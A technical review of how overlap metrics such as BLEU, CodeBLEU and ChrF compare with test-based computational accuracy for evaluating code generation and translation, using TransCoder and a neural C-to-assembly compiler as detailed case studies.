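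The table gives each score's correlation with the developer's scores.

| System | BLEU | Text edits | Tree edits | Graph edits | RUBY | Translations with a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mppSMT | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.820 | 0.910 | 0.815 | 239 of 375 |
| lpSMT | 0.570 | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.747 | 75 of 375 |
| GNMT | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.927 | 0.764 | 128 of 375 |

RUBY's average correlation with human judgement is 0.775, compared with 0.583 for BLEU. The figures for graphs are higher still, but they cover only the translations that have a graph, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

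Part of RUBY's advantage may come from detecting whether code parses. For lpSMT, it could compare only the text of 252 of the 375 translations, yet its correlation was 0.747, compared with 0.533 for text alone. RUBY divides tree and graph edits by the combined size of the two programs, but text edits by the size of the longer one. The same proportion of edits therefore lowers the score about half as much if the code parses.

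Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, instead added three further parts to BLEU:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

BLEU_weight is a 1-gram precision in which keywords such as `return` and `int` count five times as much as other tokens. Match_ast ignores names and measures the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's syntax tree. Match_df does the same for data flow, meaning which variables each variable gets its value from. It first renames the variables by order of appearance, so that different names don't lower the score. Ren and colleagues started with equal weights, but later recommended 0.1 each for BLEU and BLEU_weight and 0.4 each for Match_ast and Match_df.

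Two of their examples have almost the same BLEU score. In one, the candidate has a wrong type, uses a variable before declaring it and lacks a closing brace. In the other, the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable.

| Candidate | BLEU | Weighted | Tree | Data flow | CodeBLEU, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken in several places | 75.4 | 74.9 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
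| One variable renamed | 75.7 | 76.5 | 100 | 100 | 88.0 |

The two CodeBLEU scores differ by 18 points, but 69.7 is still high for code that does not compile. In a third example, a function that should return the average of a list ends in `return x` instead of `return y`. BLEU is 95.5 and the tree match is 100, so only the data-flow part can lower CodeBLEU much. All four parts average over the program, so one fatal error in a long function lowers CodeBLEU only a little, as with BLEU.

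Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.967 for writing Java from descriptions, 0.940 for translating Java to C#, and 0.923 for fixing bugs. CodeBLEU's correlations on the same tasks were 0.977, 0.970 and 0.979. Exact match had a higher correlation than either on bug fixing, at 0.999. These correlations are much higher than Tran and colleagues' because they were calculated from the average scores of whole systems instead of scores for single programs. Averaging removes much of the effect of chance differences in style, as Papineni and colleagues had argued for prose. But each correlation is based on only three or four systems, far too few to establish that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU.

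The bug-fixing results also show that a system can perform poorly and still get a high BLEU score. The weakest system had a BLEU score of 90.4, although only 3% of its outputs matched the reference exactly and the programmers rated it 1.4 out of 5. The best had a BLEU score of 92.8, 17.6% exact matches and a rating of 2.0. Most of a buggy function is already correct, so copying it unchanged gives a score close to the maximum. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, describe this as a general problem with scoring edits, because the text shared by all versions of a document largely determines the score. For a fix of a given size, leaving the bug in place scores higher in a longer function.

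Common sequences such as `) {` also raise BLEU between unrelated programs. *CrystalBLEU* (2022) describes a version of BLEU that leaves them out. The accompanying software counts every 1- to 4-gram in a large body of code and ignores the 500 most common when it computes the score. *CrystalBLEU* reports that, on three datasets, the new score was 1.9 to 4.5 times better than BLEU and CodeBLEU at distinguishing similar from dissimilar programs. Like BLEU, it works on incomplete code in any language.

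It is easier to tell related programs from unrelated ones than to tell a working program from one that is almost correct, and CrystalBLEU may not help much with the harder task. It ignores the most common n-grams, which may include single operators such as `<`. If so, writing `<` instead of `>` would lower only the precisions for longer sequences.

### Small gaps between scores

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) tested BLEU, RUBY, CodeBLEU and three other overlap scores with more judges and more realistic competing systems. It used 472 programming questions from CoNaLa, a collection of mostly one-line Python answers, and 66 tasks from Hearthstone, where each program is a class defining a card in a computer game. Programmers rated each output from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), with about four ratings per output.

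On CoNaLa, Codex had a BLEU score of 33.0 and its closest rival, a smaller model called tranX, had 33.1. On the programmers' ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, Codex scored 59.9 and tranX 40.1. These two real systems have almost the same BLEU score but very different quality, a mismatch that Tran and colleagues had to construct artificially. RUBY failed similarly, giving scores of 43.3 and 43.5 to two systems that the programmers rated at 8.7 and 26.7.

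Evtikhiev and colleagues had only five systems for CoNaLa and two for Hearthstone, so they created more by swapping outputs. To improve a system, they took its worst outputs, between 1% and 30% of the total, and replaced them with better ones from other systems. They made worse versions in the same way. This gave 81 systems for CoNaLa and 29 for Hearthstone. For each pair of systems, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the test questions to test whether the difference in score was larger than chance would explain, and did the same for the ratings.

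For all six scores, a gap of less than two points was often not statistically significant. On CoNaLa, 590 pairs of systems differed by less than two BLEU points, but only 192 of those differences were significant. Evtikhiev and colleagues say that a gap of less than two points, even a significant one, is not enough to call one model better. They recommend a gap of at least five points on CoNaLa and two on Hearthstone to match human judgement with 95% confidence.

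These thresholds are too low for BLEU itself. On CoNaLa, BLEU disagreed with the ratings for 12% of the pairs whose BLEU scores differed by five to ten points. On Hearthstone, it disagreed for 27% of the pairs whose scores differed by four points or more. The table gives the overall share of pairs on which each score disagreed with the ratings, including pairs where only the score or only the ratings showed a significant difference.

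| Score | What it compares | CoNaLa | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | short runs of characters | 8.5% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | longest shared sequence of tokens | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| METEOR | single tokens, with a penalty if scattered | 14.2% | 42.1% |
| CodeBLEU | tokens, syntax trees and data flow | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 1- to 4-grams | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| RUBY | graphs, trees or text | 19.2% | 33.6% |

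ChrF, which Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend, uses no information about programming languages, yet it did better than CodeBLEU and RUBY, the two scores designed for code. Those two may have done worse on CoNaLa because its one-line programs have little structure to compare. That cannot explain their results on Hearthstone, where the programs are whole classes. But the Hearthstone figures are less reliable, because all 29 systems derive from two whose quality the programmers could not tell apart. The constructed systems also share many outputs, so the pairs of systems are far from independent.

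Average scores can also hide whether a model is useful. Given a question about joining a list of strings, one system wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which is useless but has a BLEU score of 48. Evtikhiev and colleagues imagine one model that always gives answers like this and another that is perfect half the time and scores zero otherwise. Both would average about 50, although only the second would be useful.

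### The case for overlap scores

Evtikhiev and colleagues nevertheless expected overlap scores to remain useful, partly because setting up tests for each new language takes work, a point Ren and colleagues also make. This is a good reason to use overlap scores for fragments that cannot run by themselves. It is a weaker reason for complete functions, because a model can write new inputs and running the reference function on them gives the expected outputs.

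Overlap scores also give credit for partial work. Evtikhiev and colleagues use the example of removing empty entries from a Python dictionary. One attempt, `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`, has one closing bracket too many, while another, `list(d.values())`, does not attempt the task. Both fail every test, but a programmer could easily fix the first. Overlap with a reference roughly indicates how much work remains, though a candidate that looks nothing like the reference can also be one edit away from working.

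Partial credit is also useful during training. In *CodeForge-MA*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) trained models to write code in six languages and used CodeBLEU to check that training was stable. They did not use it to choose between models or as the training reward, which was the share of tests passed. In their final results, the scores were far enough apart for even a rough measure like CodeBLEU to rank the six smaller models in the same order as pass@1, and the six larger ones in the same order as the competition's correctness score.

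Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (July 2026), in *PROBE*, found that this agreement has limits. They asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to solve 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages, and measured correctness and CodeBLEU. To allow for different styles, they compared each program with up to 250 correct solutions and kept the highest CodeBLEU score. They left Rust out of the CodeBLEU comparison because their scoring tool did not fully support it.

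Stronger models generally had higher CodeBLEU scores, but the two strongest had nearly the same scores. In C++, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 65, although GPT-4.1-mini's programs passed 68% of tests on average and Gemini's passed 57%. In Java, Gemini scored slightly higher, at 62 to 61, although GPT-4.1-mini's programs passed 69% of tests and Gemini's passed 59%.

Nogueira and colleagues then let the models revise each failed program up to twice, using the compiler's error message or a report of what else had gone wrong. Pass@1 rose by five percentage points on average, mainly because more programs compiled, but CodeBLEU hardly changed. Most of the edits were small, such as adding a missing import, which is enough to make a program work but leaves nearly all of its text and structure unchanged.

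Averaging also hides such repairs. If 5% of programs start working and each gains ten CodeBLEU points, the average rises by half a point, well within the range that Evtikhiev and colleagues would disregard. The earlier CodeBLEU scores may have correctly indicated that these programs were close to a solution, but the increase doesn't show that they now work.

Nogueira and colleagues also grouped the problems into four levels by the length and complexity of their Python solutions. From the easiest level to the hardest, pass@1 fell from 77% to 20% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 39% to 3% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. CodeBLEU also fell, from 71 to 40 in C++ and from 61 to 28 in Python, and its plain n-gram component fell from 27 to 7 on average. Overlap stays steady only if errors are local, as they often are in translations. These models wrote their programs from a description, and a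 longer program can differ from every reference in more ways, whether or not it works.

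## TransCoder and the introduction of computational accuracy

Lachaux and colleagues scored the same translations by exact match, BLEU and computational accuracy, and reported the average length of the functions. Their results can therefore be used to compare BLEU with correctness on real code without a human judge, and to check the formulas for exact match and BLEU against errors a model actually made.

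### The model and its test set

TransCoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One half of it reads a function and the other half writes the translation. Lachaux and colleagues trained it without pairs of equivalent programs, because no large collection of such pairs exists for C++, Java and Python. They used code in those languages from a public collection of more than 2.8 million GitHub repositories.

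The training had three parts. The model first learned to fill in hidden tokens in code. All three languages share digits, operators and keywords such as `for` and `if`, which led the model to represent similar code in a similar way whatever its language. It then learned to restore functions whose tokens had been randomly deleted, hidden and shuffled. The last part was back-translation, in which the model translated, for example, a Python function into C++ and then learned to recover the original Python from that C++. Even a bad translation gave a useful training pair, because the Python side was real code.

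Lachaux and colleagues drew their test material from 852 functions on GeeksforGeeks, a website with solutions to programming problems in several languages. Each function exists in Java, C++ and Python, with a similar algorithm in each. After setting some aside for validation and dropping those without working tests, they had 481 functions for translation into Java, 466 for C++ and 463 for Python. The functions averaged 112 tokens in Java, 106 in C++ and 103 in Python.

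TransCoder's evaluation was not the first to score generated programs by running them. A year earlier, in *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had a model turn pseudocode into C++ line by line, and accepted a program only if it compiled and passed every test. They rejected exact match and BLEU because code can be written differently and still do the same thing, as with `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`. To score a single line, they put it into the correct program and ran the tests. Most lines passed, but only about a quarter of whole programs did when the model used its first choice for every line. The programs averaged 14.7 lines, so 91% accuracy per line would produce this result if errors were independent.

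Kulal and colleagues took their tests from a programming-contest site, with about 39 per program. Lachaux and colleagues needed only a correct function to produce tests, but random inputs don't suit every function. One function in the set checks whether a string of digits represents a number divisible by 13. Given strings of random letters, it would always return "false", so a translation that always returned "false" would pass. Lachaux and colleagues therefore drew the characters in turn from letters, all ten digits, and only 0 and 1.

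Ten random numbers have a 45% chance of including no multiple of 13, so a function that checks for divisibility by 13 could give the same output for all ten. Lachaux and colleagues therefore checked every test script in which the function gave the same output for all ten inputs, and changed it by hand if necessary. They did the same for functions that change their arguments or print something, and removed functions that mainly print or write to a file. They also ran each reference against a copy of itself, and kept the script only if the copy got a perfect score in under ten seconds.

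### Scores in six directions

The table gives the three scores for each direction of translation, followed by the reasons for failure. All figures except BLEU are percentages of the test functions. Python has no separate compilation step, so its syntax errors count as crashes.

| Direction | Exact match | BLEU | Computational accuracy | Does not compile | Crashes | Wrong output | Times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
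| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 27.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 | 0 | 36.5 | 18.1 | 0.9 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 | 0 | 31.8 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 | 4.9 | 32.6 | 1.3 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

Most failed translations from C++ to Java don't compile, sometimes because of a small mistake. One translation returns `Math.pow(n, 2)` from a function that should return a whole number. Java rejects this because `Math.pow` returns a decimal number, and converting the result to a whole number would fix the program. From Python to C++, nearly half of the failed translations run normally but return a wrong answer.

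Errors like these are easy to misjudge by reading the code. In C++, `!(n & 1)` is true if n is even. TransCoder copied this expression into Java, which rejects it because `!` works only on true-or-false values. Lachaux and colleagues suggest `~` instead, but Java would reject that too, because `~` returns a number rather than true or false. The expression `(n & 1) == 0` would work.

Lachaux and colleagues conclude that BLEU "does not correlate well with the computational accuracy", but in their own averages for the six translation directions, the two measures have a correlation of 0.985 and rank the directions in the same order. The correlation is still 0.95 among the four lowest-scoring directions, so it isn't due to the two high scores. Exact match has a lower correlation with computational accuracy, 0.82, and ranks C++ to Java fifth, although that direction has the second-highest computational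 accuracy.

The TransCoder paper correctly describes BLEU as "relatively flat". Across the four lowest-scoring translation directions, computational accuracy rises from 24.7% (Python to Java) to 44.5% (C++ to Python), while BLEU rises only from 64.6 to 70.1. The BLEU scores put the directions in the right order, but they don't show that translations from C++ to Python work nearly twice as often as those from Python to Java.

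Six averages also provide no evidence about single programs. Of the translations from Java to C++, 19.1% fail. If BLEU were a simple average over functions and every working translation scored 100, the failed ones would need to average 84 for the overall average to reach 97.0. That score is well above the average for all translations from C++ to Python, almost half of which work.

### One translation or the best of 25

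These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Lachaux and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps the N most probable partial translations at each step and ends with N complete ones. Their "Beam N" score is the share of functions for which at least one of the N translations works, and "Beam N - Top 1" is the share for which the most probable one works.

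| Direction | Greedy | Top 1 of 10 | Any of 10 | Any of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 80.9 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| C++ to Java | 60.9 | 65.1 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| Java to Python | 35.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
| Average of all six | 46.4 | 51.6 | 65.0 | 69.3 |

A conference reviewer of Lachaux and colleagues' paper objected that the names "Beam 1" and "Beam 5" hid a difference in the test, since the wider beam gives the system five chances instead of one. The reviewer proposed calling the scores CA@1 and CA@5, for computational accuracy with one or five attempts, and Lachaux and colleagues agreed. On average, accepting any of ten candidates adds 18.6 points over greedy decoding. Of these, 5.3 come from a better search for a single answer and 13.3 from the extra attempts.

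CA@N resembles pass@k, but the candidates in a beam are not independent samples. They often differ only in details, such as a variable's type or `/` instead of `//`. Such a difference can fix a translation that is wrong in one place, but it helps less if the translation gets the function's overall logic wrong.

Facebook AI's announcement, *Deep learning to translate between programming languages* (2020), reported that TransCoder correctly translated 74.8% of functions from C++ to Java, compared with 61.0% for a commercial program. TransCoder's figure allows 25 attempts per function, while the commercial program produces one translation. With one answer, TransCoder scored 60.9% by greedy decoding and 65.1% with a beam of ten, so its lead was about four points at most, rather than fourteen.

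Extra attempts are useful in practice for translation, because the user already has a working program and can run it to get the expected outputs, then keep a candidate that reproduces them. Rozière, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to training in *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*. They generated tests for about 100,000 Java functions, had existing models write 20 translations of each function, and trained a new model, TransCoder-ST, on translations that passed. Average CA@1 with a beam of ten rose from 51.7% to 66.3%.

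Rozière and colleagues also reported the effects of beam width and number of attempts separately. Widening the beam from 1 to 20 raised TransCoder-ST's CA@1 only from 64.7% to 66.3%. The success rate was 77.2% when any of the 20 candidates could be correct.

### Results by length

Two of the four reviewers asked about function length. One pointed out that the functions averaged about 110 tokens and wanted results on longer functions or on several functions in one file. The other expected translations to get worse as functions got longer, and asked for numbers.

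Lachaux and colleagues replied that, for C++ to Python with a beam of ten, accuracy was 72% for functions under 45 tokens, 30% for those between 100 and 120, and 10% for those over 210. A constant fatal error rate of 1% per token would produce similar accuracies of 72% at 33 tokens, 33% at 110 and 8% at 250. But many other curves would also fit three points, and longer functions may also be harder.

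They later published a fuller breakdown for the same direction.

| Tokens | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|
| under 30 | 93.0% |
| 30–49 | 91.7% |
| 50–60 | 93.5% |
| 61–71 | 71.7% |
| 72–84 | 70.2% |
| 85–98 | 56.3% |
| 99–120 | 37.0% |
| 121–146 | 42.2% |
| 147–178 | 39.6% |
| 179–325 | 28.3% |

They label these figures CA@1, but they are almost certainly CA@10. The groups seem to be nearly equal in size, and their average is 62%. That matches the CA@10 of 62.0% for C++ to Python with a beam of ten, where CA@1 is only 46.9%. This would also explain why the percentages are so much higher than those in the reply to the reviewers.

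With ten attempts, accuracy stays above 90% up to 60 tokens, drops to about 40% by 100 tokens, and then changes little until the longest group, so it doesn't fall exponentially. The model can make an occasional error on a short function and still get it right in one of the ten attempts. The plateau after 100 tokens may mean that some functions are easy for the model whatever their length, but each group has only about 46 functions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

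These figures confirm that correctness falls with length on real translations. They don't test whether BLEU stays nearly constant, as predicted, because Lachaux and colleagues did not break BLEU down by length. They also don't cover the longer functions and whole files that the first reviewer asked for.

### Checking the length model

The average scores offer another check. In the simple model, BLEU is 100(1−e)^2.5 and exact match is (1−e)^L, so BLEU alone predicts exact match:

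$$\text{exact match} \approx \left(\frac{\text{BLEU}}{100}\right)^{L/2.5}$$

The table compares two predictions with the observed scores. The first treats every function as having the average length. The second uses the midpoints of the ten length groups, scaled to the average length in each target language.

| Direction | Error rate implied by BLEU | Exact match predicted, average length | Exact match predicted, varied lengths | Exact match observed |
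|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 1.2% | 28% | 35% | 24.7% |
| C++ to Java | 6.1% | 0.09% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| C++ to Python | 13.2% | under 0.0001% | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| Java to Python | 14.2% | under 0.0001% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Python to C++ | 15.6% | under 0.0001% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Python to Java | 16.0% | under 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

When applied at the average function length, the model predicts the exact-match rate well for Java to C++ but poorly for every other language pair. From C++ to Java, it predicts less than one exact match among the 481 functions, but there were about 15. Short functions account for most of this gap. With a per-token error rate of 6.1%, a function of 25 tokens has a 21% chance of matching its reference exactly, while one of 112 tokens has almost none. Accounting for the variation in length raises the prediction for C++ to Java to 3.0%, close to the observed 3.1%.

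The same correction makes the prediction for Java to C++ worse, so the prediction's good fit at the average length was partly luck. Fewer functions match exactly than predicted, possibly because errors in this direction are spread across functions more evenly than they would be by chance. If most functions differ from the reference in one or two small ways, few match exactly even though BLEU is very high.

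Varied lengths do not fully explain the results for the four directions that involve Python. Exact match there is between 8 and 25 times as high as predicted, probably because errors cluster. For example, one of TransCoder's published translations from C++ to Java renames `max_len` to `maxLen` and `ending_index` to `endingIndex`, following the usual Java style. If the reference kept the C++ names, these two choices would produce eleven wrong tokens. The prediction is calculated as if these were eleven separate errors, any of which could have spoiled an otherwise perfect function.

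Errors in Python translations may cover whole expressions, since loops and conditions often look different in Python than in the other two languages. Suppose that in translations from C++ to Python, a run of six wrong tokens begins at one token in 22. BLEU would then be about 70.5 and exact match about 6.5%, compared with the observed 70.1 and 6.7%. This does not prove that the errors come in runs of six, because two adjustable numbers can nearly always fit two results. But that much clustering is plausible, since six tokens is the length of a short expression.

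Harmless departures such as renamed variables also explain why computational accuracy is much higher than exact match. If a program works with probability (1−qe)^L, where q is the share of departures that break it, the observed computational accuracy at the average lengths implies that q is 17% for Java to C++ and between 6% and 8% for the other five directions. These figures are rough because e is calculated as if errors were independent, although they cluster.

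The similar values of q also explain why BLEU and computational accuracy rise and fall together in TransCoder's results. BLEU depends on all departures from the reference, so it is a good guide to the number of fatal ones as long as they make up about the same share of the total. That share is roughly constant across the six directions in which TransCoder translates, but it may vary between models.

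*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven systems on a cleaned version of TransCoder's test set, which has 568 problems, and on two other collections. VIM-PT, a small model trained specifically for code translation, had CodeBLEU scores close to those of UniTrans, a system built on GPT-3.5. On the cleaned TransCoder problems, however, VIM-PT's computational accuracy was 45.3% and UniTrans's was 91.7%. The two systems' translations were about equally similar to the references, but VIM-PT's differences from them made the translation incorrect far more often.

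Fan and colleagues also compared the CodeBLEU scores of working and failed translations. For the small specialized models, working translations scored 16 to 28 points higher on average. For large language models and systems built on them, the gap was only 10 to 13 points. CodeBLEU is therefore somewhat informative about whether a translation works, but less so for the models people are now most likely to use.

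### When the reference and the original disagree

One reviewer of Lachaux and colleagues' paper wrote that passing unit tests is "not a great metric either", though much better than exact match. One weakness is that the reference can behave differently from the original program. For example, `(a + b) // 2` in Python gives a different result from the C++ function when the sum is negative and odd.

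If a and b are random integers from −100 to 100, about a quarter of pairs have a negative odd sum. Ten tests comparing the translation with the C++ original would therefore expose the difference about 94% of the time, but tests against a Python reference that also uses `//` would never expose it.

Rozière and colleagues found the same kind of conflict with large numbers. A Java function that computes factorials with long integers returns a negative number for 21 because the result is too large for that type. Python's integers have no fixed size, so an ordinary Python version returns the right answer. A translation that reproduces Java's limit can fail TransCoder's tests, even though it is more faithful to the original. The people who wrote the functions probably assumed nobody would use them on such large inputs.

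Computational accuracy can fall when a model's translations become more faithful to the original programs. Rozière and colleagues trained one version of their model in rounds, using translations that agreed with the Java originals on generated tests. The model had more training examples in the fourth round than in the third, but its average computational accuracy on TransCoder's test set fell from 63.1% to 59.4%. They explain that it had learned to write more translations that passed their tests, some of which were incompatible with TransCoder's tests.

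Later papers don't always define the measure the same way. *Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation* (2025) calls computational accuracy "standard practice" and cites Lachaux and colleagues for it, but defines it as agreement with the source program. For most functions, this gives the same result as the original definition. The results differ where the languages do, such as in rounding and overflow, and these are also the cases where a translator most needs checking.

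### Scores since 2020

The table shows how average computational accuracy on TransCoder's problems has risen. The first two rows use the full test set and the most probable translation from a beam of ten. The other rows come from Fan and colleagues, who used the cleaned test set and one translation per function.

| System | Problems | Average computational accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | full set | 51.7% |
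| TransCoder-ST | full set | 66.3% |
| TransCoder-ST | cleaned set | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | cleaned set | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | cleaned set | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | cleaned set | 90.1% |
| UniTrans | cleaned set | 91.7% |

A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the test set no longer separates good models well. Some of the remaining failures may come from differences in rounding and overflow, which a better model would not necessarily handle as the tests require. The GeeksforGeeks solutions have also been public for years, so they may be in the training data of large models.

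Accuracy has improved most in the direction that was hardest for TransCoder, Python to Java. BabelCoder (2025) reached 92.2% with GPT-4o, compared with TransCoder's 24.7%. However, BabelCoder can compile and repair its translations before submitting them, so part of the gain comes from extra attempts.

Translation from Python remains harder than translation into it, though the size of the gap depends on the test. On the cleaned TransCoder set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.3% from C++ to Python and 82.7% from Python to C++. On G-TransEval, another collection Fan and colleagues used, the scores were 99.3% and 76.3%. Python programs usually omit variable types, so a model translating them into C++ has to infer the types. In *TRACE* (2026), a study of the efficiency of translated code, Claude 4 in its reasoning mode passed 98.6% of tasks from Java to Python, 94.5% from Python to Java and 86.7%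 from Python to C++.

TransCoder's problems also leave out much of ordinary programming, so high scores on them don't show that a system can handle it. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) pointed out that none of the functions define or use classes, or call user-written functions other than themselves. In its summary of the reviews, the conference similarly asked Lachaux and colleagues to acknowledge earlier in the paper that they covered only small, self-contained pieces of code.

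Fan and colleagues tested the translation of whole classes with ClassEval-T, a collection of 94 problems. They left out the small specialized models, mainly because the classes were too long for them. Large language models usually produced classes that compiled, but far fewer of these worked correctly, and accuracy was much lower than on single functions. This result at least partly answers the reviewer who asked about longer code. But the drop cannot be attributed to length alone, because a class's methods depend on each other, which makes it harder to translate than a single function of the same length.

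## A neural compiler and a neural decompiler

Lachaux and colleagues published only average BLEU scores, but *Learning C to x86 Translation* (Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle, 2021) gives both BLEU and test results for each of 64 functions. Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle trained transformers to do the job of a compiler, turning C functions into x86 assembly, the readable form of the processor's instructions.

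### Compiling C to assembly

Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle compiled about a million C functions from GitHub with GCC, a standard compiler, with optimizations off. They dropped every pair whose C and assembly together exceeded 314 tokens, which left about 500,000 for training. The C functions averaged 45 tokens and their assembly 132, so the model's output is about three times as long as its input.

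The GitHub functions call other functions that are missing from the collection, so they compile but cannot run. To measure computational accuracy, Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle instead used 64 small functions from another collection, for tasks such as summing an array. They compared the outputs with those of GCC's version on random inputs. They took the best of five candidates from a beam search, so their accuracy figures seem to allow five attempts per function.

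The table shows seven of their nine models. The last column is for 1,000 of the GitHub functions, which they kept out of training.

| Model | Parameters | Working, of 64 | BLEU on the 64 | BLEU on GitHub functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31M | 0 | 32.7 | 47.5 |
| Medium | 143M | 18 | 78.0 | 89.5 |
| Big | 193M | 19 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Big, half the data | 193M | 13 | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Big, larger vocabulary | 210M | 20 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
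| Big, trained twice as long | 193M | 21 | 78.1 | 90.2 |
| Largest | 252M | 19 | 78.2 | 89.8 |

The model with the highest BLEU score got 20 of the 64 functions right. The most accurate model got 21 right with a BLEU score 1.4 points lower, but a difference of one function could be chance. Halving the training data had a clearer effect on the big model, which went from 19 correct functions to 13. Its BLEU score fell by only 1.2 points, less than the two points that Evtikhiev and colleagues would disregard.

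The small model's outputs were unrelated to its inputs, and it sometimes gave the same output for different functions. It still scored 47.5 on the GitHub functions, because GCC starts and ends nearly every function with the same few lines. Its output on those functions was also valid assembly 98.5% of the time, more often than any other model's.

The number of working functions rises from 0 to 18 between the two smallest models. Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle commented that judging code only as right or wrong may cause sharp accuracy curves. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same argument in general two years later.

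### BLEU for single functions

The rest of the results are for the most accurate model. Its BLEU score of 78.1 is the plain average of the 64 functions' scores, so longer functions get no extra weight.

| Function | C tokens | Array parameters | BLEU | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dot` | 51 | 2 | 97.5 | no |
| `clamp` | 45 | 1 | 96.8 | no |
| `vfill` | 37 | 3 parameters, 1 array | 96.0 | no |
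| `count_odds` | 52 | 1 | 87.6 | yes |
| `int_sqrt` | 43 | 0 | 86.3 | yes |
| `digits` | 31 | 0 | 82.3 | yes |

The assembly for `dot` is valid and almost identical to GCC's, but it gives wrong results. `count_odds` works with a score ten points lower.

These are exceptions, though. Of the 21 functions that score above 90, 18 work, and of the 43 below 90, only three do. If we pick one working and one failed function at random, the working one has the higher BLEU score 95% of the time. The cutoff of 90 would probably separate working from failed functions less well on new data, because it was chosen after the results were known.

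Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle report a correlation of 0.536 between BLEU and correctness, and conclude that BLEU cannot replace tests. The correlation looks low given how well BLEU separates correct functions from failed ones, because the failed functions' scores are spread between 0 and 97.5. Their conclusion is right for anyone who needs to know whether a particular function works, since three of the 21 functions with the best scores fail.

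Exact match would be zero, because an output identical to the reference scores 100 BLEU and the highest score is 98.3. The likely cause is a missing `endbr64`, a security instruction that GCC puts at the start of each reference function. The published samples of working output all lack it, but they still work because it does not affect the result. Omitting it from a function of 140 assembly tokens would by itself lower BLEU to about 98, and 11 of the 21 working functions score between 97.6 and 98.3. If `dot` has about 200 tokens, the missing instruction and one wrong token would explain its score of 97.5.

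### Length and difficulty

Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle also correlated correctness with several properties of the C functions.

| Property of the C function | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| Tokens | −0.269 |
| Lines | +0.174 (not significant) |
| Parameters | −0.607 |
| Pointer parameters, usually arrays | −0.573 |

Length in tokens has a modest effect and, if anything, functions with more lines do slightly better. The number of parameters matters much more. Grouping the 64 functions by length shows why the correlation with tokens is weak.

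| C tokens | Functions | Working | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 40 | 20 | 7 | 84.7 |
| 40–54 | 27 | 13 | 87.9 |
| 55–66 | 11 | 1 | 71.3 |
| over 80 | 6 | 0 | 24.3 |

Correctness doesn't decline steadily. It is higher at 40–54 tokens than below 40, then collapses. The shortest function of all, with 14 tokens, fails.

Arrays explain most of the failures among the shorter functions. Of the 47 functions under 55 tokens, 12 of the 14 without array parameters work, 8 of the 24 with one array do, and none of the 9 with two or more do. Judging by their names, the working functions with an array all return a single number, such as a sum or a position, while those that change an array's contents, such as `array_inc`, fail. This also accounts for the positive correlation with lines, because all 18 functions with exactly five lines fail, and these are typically a single loop that updates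 an array.

One published error shows why arrays are difficult. To find an element, the assembly must multiply its index by four, because each integer takes up four bytes. In one candidate for a search function, the model added the index without multiplying it, and the program still ran and passed five of the nine tests. C leaves this multiplication implicit, so the model has to supply an operation that is not in its input. A function with three arrays gives it more places to make a mistake.

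The length model therefore predicts correctness poorly for shorter functions, because the per-token error rate depends so much on what the tokens do. Length matters more for longer functions. Of the 43 failures, 27 are not valid assembly, and Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle found that most of these stop too early, often in the middle of an instruction.

The model stops too early if it produces one wrong token, the marker that ends the program, and a longer output gives it more places to make that mistake. The training data probably made this worse. At the average ratio of assembly to C, a function of about 79 C tokens reaches the limit of 314 assembly tokens, so the six functions over 80 C tokens are probably longer than any the model trained on.

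This one wrong token also lowers BLEU sharply, unlike a wrong comparison sign. An output that is perfect until it stops 55% of the way through scores 44, the score that `sum_of_positives`, with 91 C tokens, received. For the longest function, which has 157 C tokens and a reference of more than 200 lines, the model wrote a short, valid function that stores its arguments and returns, which scored 0. BLEU falls with length here, from the high 80s to the 20s, because the errors on long functions are no longer local.

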